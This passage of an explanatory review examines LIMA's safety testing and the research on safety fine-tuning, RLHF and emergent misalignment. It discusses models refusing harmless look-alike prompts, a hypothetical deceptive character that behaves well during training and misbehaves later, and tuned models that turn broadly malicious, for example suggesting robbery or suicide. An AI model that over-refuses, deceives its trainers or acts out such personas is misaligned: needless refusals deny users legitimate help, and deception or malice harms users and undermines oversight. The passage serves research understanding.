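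The bigger problem is that Zhou and colleagues report safety results only for LIMA, even though the other chatbots had answered the same 30 prompts for the preference test. In *MetaAI*, Nardo estimated that running the safety test on the other chatbots would have taken two to five hours. Without those results, readers can't tell whether LIMA's 80% is better or worse than DaVinci003's rate. Thirty prompts would probably have been too few anyway, because telling 80% from 95% with 80% power takes about 70 prompts per chatbot if the two sets of answers are independent.

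Nardo also objected that the researchers wrote most of the test prompts themselves, and compared them to a cryptographer who can't break his own code. The comparison doesn't quite fit, since their prompts did produce six unsafe answers. But the objection is a good reason not to compare LIMA's 80% with a score from someone else's prompts, which may be easier or harder.

The preference test was unlikely to detect these failures. The six unsafe answers were 2% of the total, so even if each had turned a win into a loss, LIMA's net preference would have dropped by only 4 points, less than half the margin of error. The unsafe answers may not even have lost, because voters were told to imagine that they had written the prompt themselves, and someone who imagines wanting to drug a dog could well prefer the answer that helps.

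### Asking the same question many times

Zhou and colleagues name unlucky samples and adversarial prompts, which people write to provoke a failure, as reasons why LIMA is less robust than commercial products. Testers need to give the chatbot the same prompt repeatedly to measure the effect of luck.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested whether four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters responded consistently to 876 harmful requests. Each model answered every request 20 times across four temperatures, and a language model classified each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The classification changed at least once on 18% to 28% of requests, depending on the model. It changed on 11% to 20% of requests within the five answers at a temperature of 0.7, which Zhou and colleagues used for LIMA.

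For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on a single answer matched the majority verdict on all 20 in 92.5% of cases. If LIMA were similar, about two of its 30 verdicts would have changed with repeated sampling. Some of the changes in verdict come from the judge rather than the model, since two judges agreed on only 89.1% of answers. The unstable requests were often about reproducing copyrighted text, where it is less clear what a safe answer is. Requests about self-harm were the most stable.

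One answer per prompt is enough to estimate a chatbot's average failure rate, but not to show which prompts it is most likely to fail on. A chatbot that fails half the time on one prompt in a hundred, and never on the rest, has the same average failure rate as one that fails 0.5% of the time on every prompt, but the first has a specific weakness that its developer could find and fix.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the failure probability of each prompt to predict problems too rare to appear in a test. Safety tests usually have hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. The researchers found that it roughly follows

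−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. In the made-up example below, a tester measures the first two rows and the formula gives the others. With each tenfold increase in n, −log Q(n) shrinks by a third.

| Prompts | Failure probability of the riskiest one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 4.6% (forecast) |
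| 100,000 | 12.9% (forecast) |

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but the forecasts are still more informative than a count of failures. A tester who sees no failures in 900 answers knows only that the average failure rate is probably below one in 300. However, the forecasts assume that users will send the same kinds of prompt as the testers did.

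Adversarial prompts violate that assumption because the people who write them are looking for weak points. Looking for weak points is also a good way for testers to discover problems, but as *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure does not show how likely it is. A safety report therefore needs both a search for failures and a random sample of realistic prompts.

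### What RLHF was meant to do

Helpfulness was one aim of early RLHF, so Nardo is only partly right to claim that RLHF was designed for safety and consistency, not to win preference votes. OpenAI presented InstructGPT as a way to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and Anthropic researchers titled an early paper *Training a helpful and harmless assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Zhou and colleagues describe the goal of reinforcement learning as a better fit to "end tasks and user preferences", so comparing LIMA with RLHF models on preference was a fair test of one of RLHF's aims.

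Training on a reward makes a model safer only if the reward penalizes harm. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a "helpful-only" version of GPT-4o that OpenAI uses internally. OpenAI removed refusals from its training data, then trained it against a reward model to answer every request. The model scored 7% on a test of malicious or unethical answers, partly because it sometimes suggested suicide to vulnerable users. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o was a milder case of a reward that left out something important.

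Nardo's claim about consistency is better supported. Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF models give less varied answers to a repeated prompt than supervised models do. But that only helps if the answer the model usually gives is safe.

### A character who misbehaves later

Nardo also offers a more theoretical argument as a personal view. A base model has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including dishonest and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on good answers makes it imitate a good character. But a bad character who behaves well at first and misbehaves later could give the same answers, so no set of good examples can rule that character out.

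Bayes' rule makes the argument precise. Let G be the good character and D the deceptive one:

P(D | examples) / P(G | examples) = [ P(D) / P(G) ] × [ P(examples | D) / P(examples | G) ]

If D would write exactly the same answers as G, the last ratio is 1, and no number of examples changes the odds. But if a character who misbehaves openly would give a good answer only 90% of the time, the probability of it giving a thousand good answers in a row is about 10⁻⁴⁶, so the examples all but rule out that character.

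This shows that good examples can't rule out a bad character that imitates a good one perfectly, but it doesn't show that such a character is likely. That depends on the starting odds, which nobody has measured. Real fine-tuning also changes billions of parameters in small steps, and may not behave much like Bayes' rule applied to a fixed set of characters.

One commenter replied that the argument does not refute the superficial alignment hypothesis, which was never a claim to "ensure" safe answers or "eliminate" harmful ones. Nardo answered that the argument was against the hypothesis's corollary, that a small set of examples is sufficient, and conceded that being safe 80% of the time might have been sufficient for Zhou and colleagues. Another commenter noted that "99.7% aligned" could mean that 99.7% of answers are good, in which case a user has an even chance of getting at least one bad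 answer in about 230. It could also mean 99.7% confidence that the model will always be safe, whoever is using it, which is a much stronger claim.

Nardo thought RLHF could in theory escape the problem because it makes the model more than a pure predictor of text. This isn't obvious, because reinforcement learning also uses a finite number of prompts and can only penalize bad behavior that appears in training. A bad character who behaved well throughout training would get the same rewards as a good one. Nardo's evidence was that RLHF had worked better than expected on GPT-4, which is encouraging but informal. Whether reinforcement learning does better here is an empirical question.

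There is some evidence that tuning a model on harmless-looking data can make it misaligned. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model write sequences of numbers, removed any numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, and tuned another model on the rest. The second model could become misaligned too. The mechanism differs from Nardo's, and a model wrote the data, whereas people wrote LIMA's examples. But the result means that reading through a training set is not enough to show that it is safe.

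### A few hundred safety examples

LIMA was trained on only 13 refusals, so it matters how much a larger set would have helped. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 general examples from Alpaca plus 100 to 2,000 safety examples, most of them refusals written by GPT-3.5.

When Bianchi and colleagues tuned a model without safety examples, 44 of the first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harm scores began to fall with 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 reduced them substantially. They got similar results with LLaMA 13B and another base model, Falcon 7B. A small amount of safety data can therefore make a model much safer, at least against direct requests. They did not test adversarial prompts, and they expect that experts could get around the training.

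The training examples also had to be phrased like the requests. When the team trained on questions ("How do I…?") instead of instructions ("Write a guide to…"), the model complied more often with unsafe instructions. The model was supposed to learn a general habit of refusing, so what it learned was surprisingly narrow. *Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) similarly argues that the results of supervised safety training in general depend on what the dataset covers.

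The safety examples also clearly made the model more likely to refuse safe requests. The team tried 50 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" The model with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as though they were dangerous. The prompts were chosen to be confusing, so the rate in ordinary use would be much lower.

General quality scores showed almost none of this. On 300 AlpacaEval prompts, with ChatGPT as the judge, the model trained with no safety examples won 30.2% of comparisons against DaVinci003. The model with 500 safety examples won 34.2%, and the one with 2,000 won 33.0%. These differences were within the margin of error, so a developer could not have used win rates alone to tell which model helped with crimes and which refused to discuss photography.

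### How further tuning weakens safety

Further fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reviews evidence that limited fine-tuning on harmful data can weaken it substantially, and *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites several studies in which even harmless data had the same effect.

Fine-tuning on safety data can make a model less safe. In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) tuned Qwen3-8B, an already post-trained reasoning model, on a safety dataset called SafeChain. Its score on AttaQ, a set of questions designed to draw out harmful answers, fell from 0.73 to 0.49 (1 is safest). They attribute the drop to noisy, loosely filtered examples. Teams that tune a finished chatbot on a thousand more examples, as the LIMO and s1 teams did, therefore can't assume that it is still as safe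 as before.

Narrow training sometimes changes a model's behavior much more broadly, which researchers call emergent misalignment. An earlier team had found that GPT-4o, tuned to write insecure code, began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang and colleagues reproduced this, then tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in a single field, such as health, law or car maintenance, and asked it 44 unrelated questions. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Models tuned on correct answers in the same fields behaved normally.

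With the size of the dataset fixed, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but with code it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Reinforcement learning also made o3-mini, a reasoning model, broadly misaligned when the researchers rewarded it for inaccurate answers.

To find out why, they compared the models' internal activity before and after tuning. One pattern that had grown stronger was what they call a "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it artificially made a normal model misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned models behave better. They suggest that the model learns such characters in pretraining, and that training on bad answers makes it more likely to act like them.

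*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) proposes instead that narrow tuning erodes the alignment a model already has. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment when they tuned a helpful-only version of GPT-4o, which had no safety training to erode.

The idea of hidden characters gives Nardo's picture some support, but good examples also had a strong effect. About 120 samples of secure code reduced misalignment in the insecure-code model to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This roughly fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, since a small dataset switched the model between behaviors it had already learned. The bad character may still have been there, though. In the experiments with mixed data, the toxic persona grew stronger with only 5% bad examples, even though the model still scored zero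 on the misalignment test.

For a dataset like LIMA's, the risk from an occasional bad answer is probably small. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that tuning on human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, while tuning on synthetic prompts and answers based on the same content did. The two kinds of data differed in both authorship and format, though, and LIMA's examples match neither kind because they are human-written prompts and answers. Wang and colleagues saw GPT-4o become mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of tuning on harmless human data.

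### Safety training on the same prompts

Jia and colleagues offer the most direct comparison of supervised and reinforcement-based safety training. They used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning, similar in size to LIMA's dataset. They tuned one copy of each model on these examples and trained another by reinforcement learning on the same prompts, using an existing reward model to score the answers. AIR-Bench measures how often a model refuses risky requests.

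| Model and training | AIR-Bench | AttaQ | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.26 | 0.37 | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| With supervised tuning | 0.59 | 0.76 | 46.9% | 47.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.66 | 0.78 | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.73 | 74.2% | 59.5% |
| With supervised tuning | 0.51 | 0.78 | 74.7% | 59.8% |
| With reinforcement learning | 0.58 | 0.81 | 75.2% | 58.3% |

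Reinforcement learning scored higher than supervised tuning on both safety tests with both models, but supervised tuning on the thousand examples produced most of the improvement. On AIR-Bench, supervised tuning gained 33 points on the DeepSeek model, compared with 40 for reinforcement learning, and 11 points on Qwen3-8B, compared with 18. Jia and colleagues also say that reinforcement learning better preserves reasoning ability, which is true for the DeepSeek model but not for Qwen3-8B's science score.

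Supervised tuning's low cost is an advantage only with the right examples. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reasoning in STAR-1, and tuning on that data raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39. The same data raised the score of IBM's Granite 4.0 Tiny, which has a different design, by only 0.02, though Granite was safer to begin with.

The comparison isn't entirely even because the reward model was trained on a large collection of preference data, which gave the reinforcement learning copies more information about good answers than the STAR-1 examples contained. The models were small, and Jia and colleagues did not test adversarial prompts.

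They also report no test of needless refusals, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on AIR-Bench. *AlphaAlign* (2025) claims that reinforcement learning can increase refusals of harmful requests while reducing needless ones, which would be an advantage over adding more refusals to a supervised dataset. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) measures both kinds of refusal for supervised and reinforcement-based methods, then averages the share of harmful requests that succeed and the share of harmless requests the model refuses. Lower is better, but a model that refuses everything and one that answers everything both score 50%, so a developer choosing between two chatbots needs to see the two rates separately.
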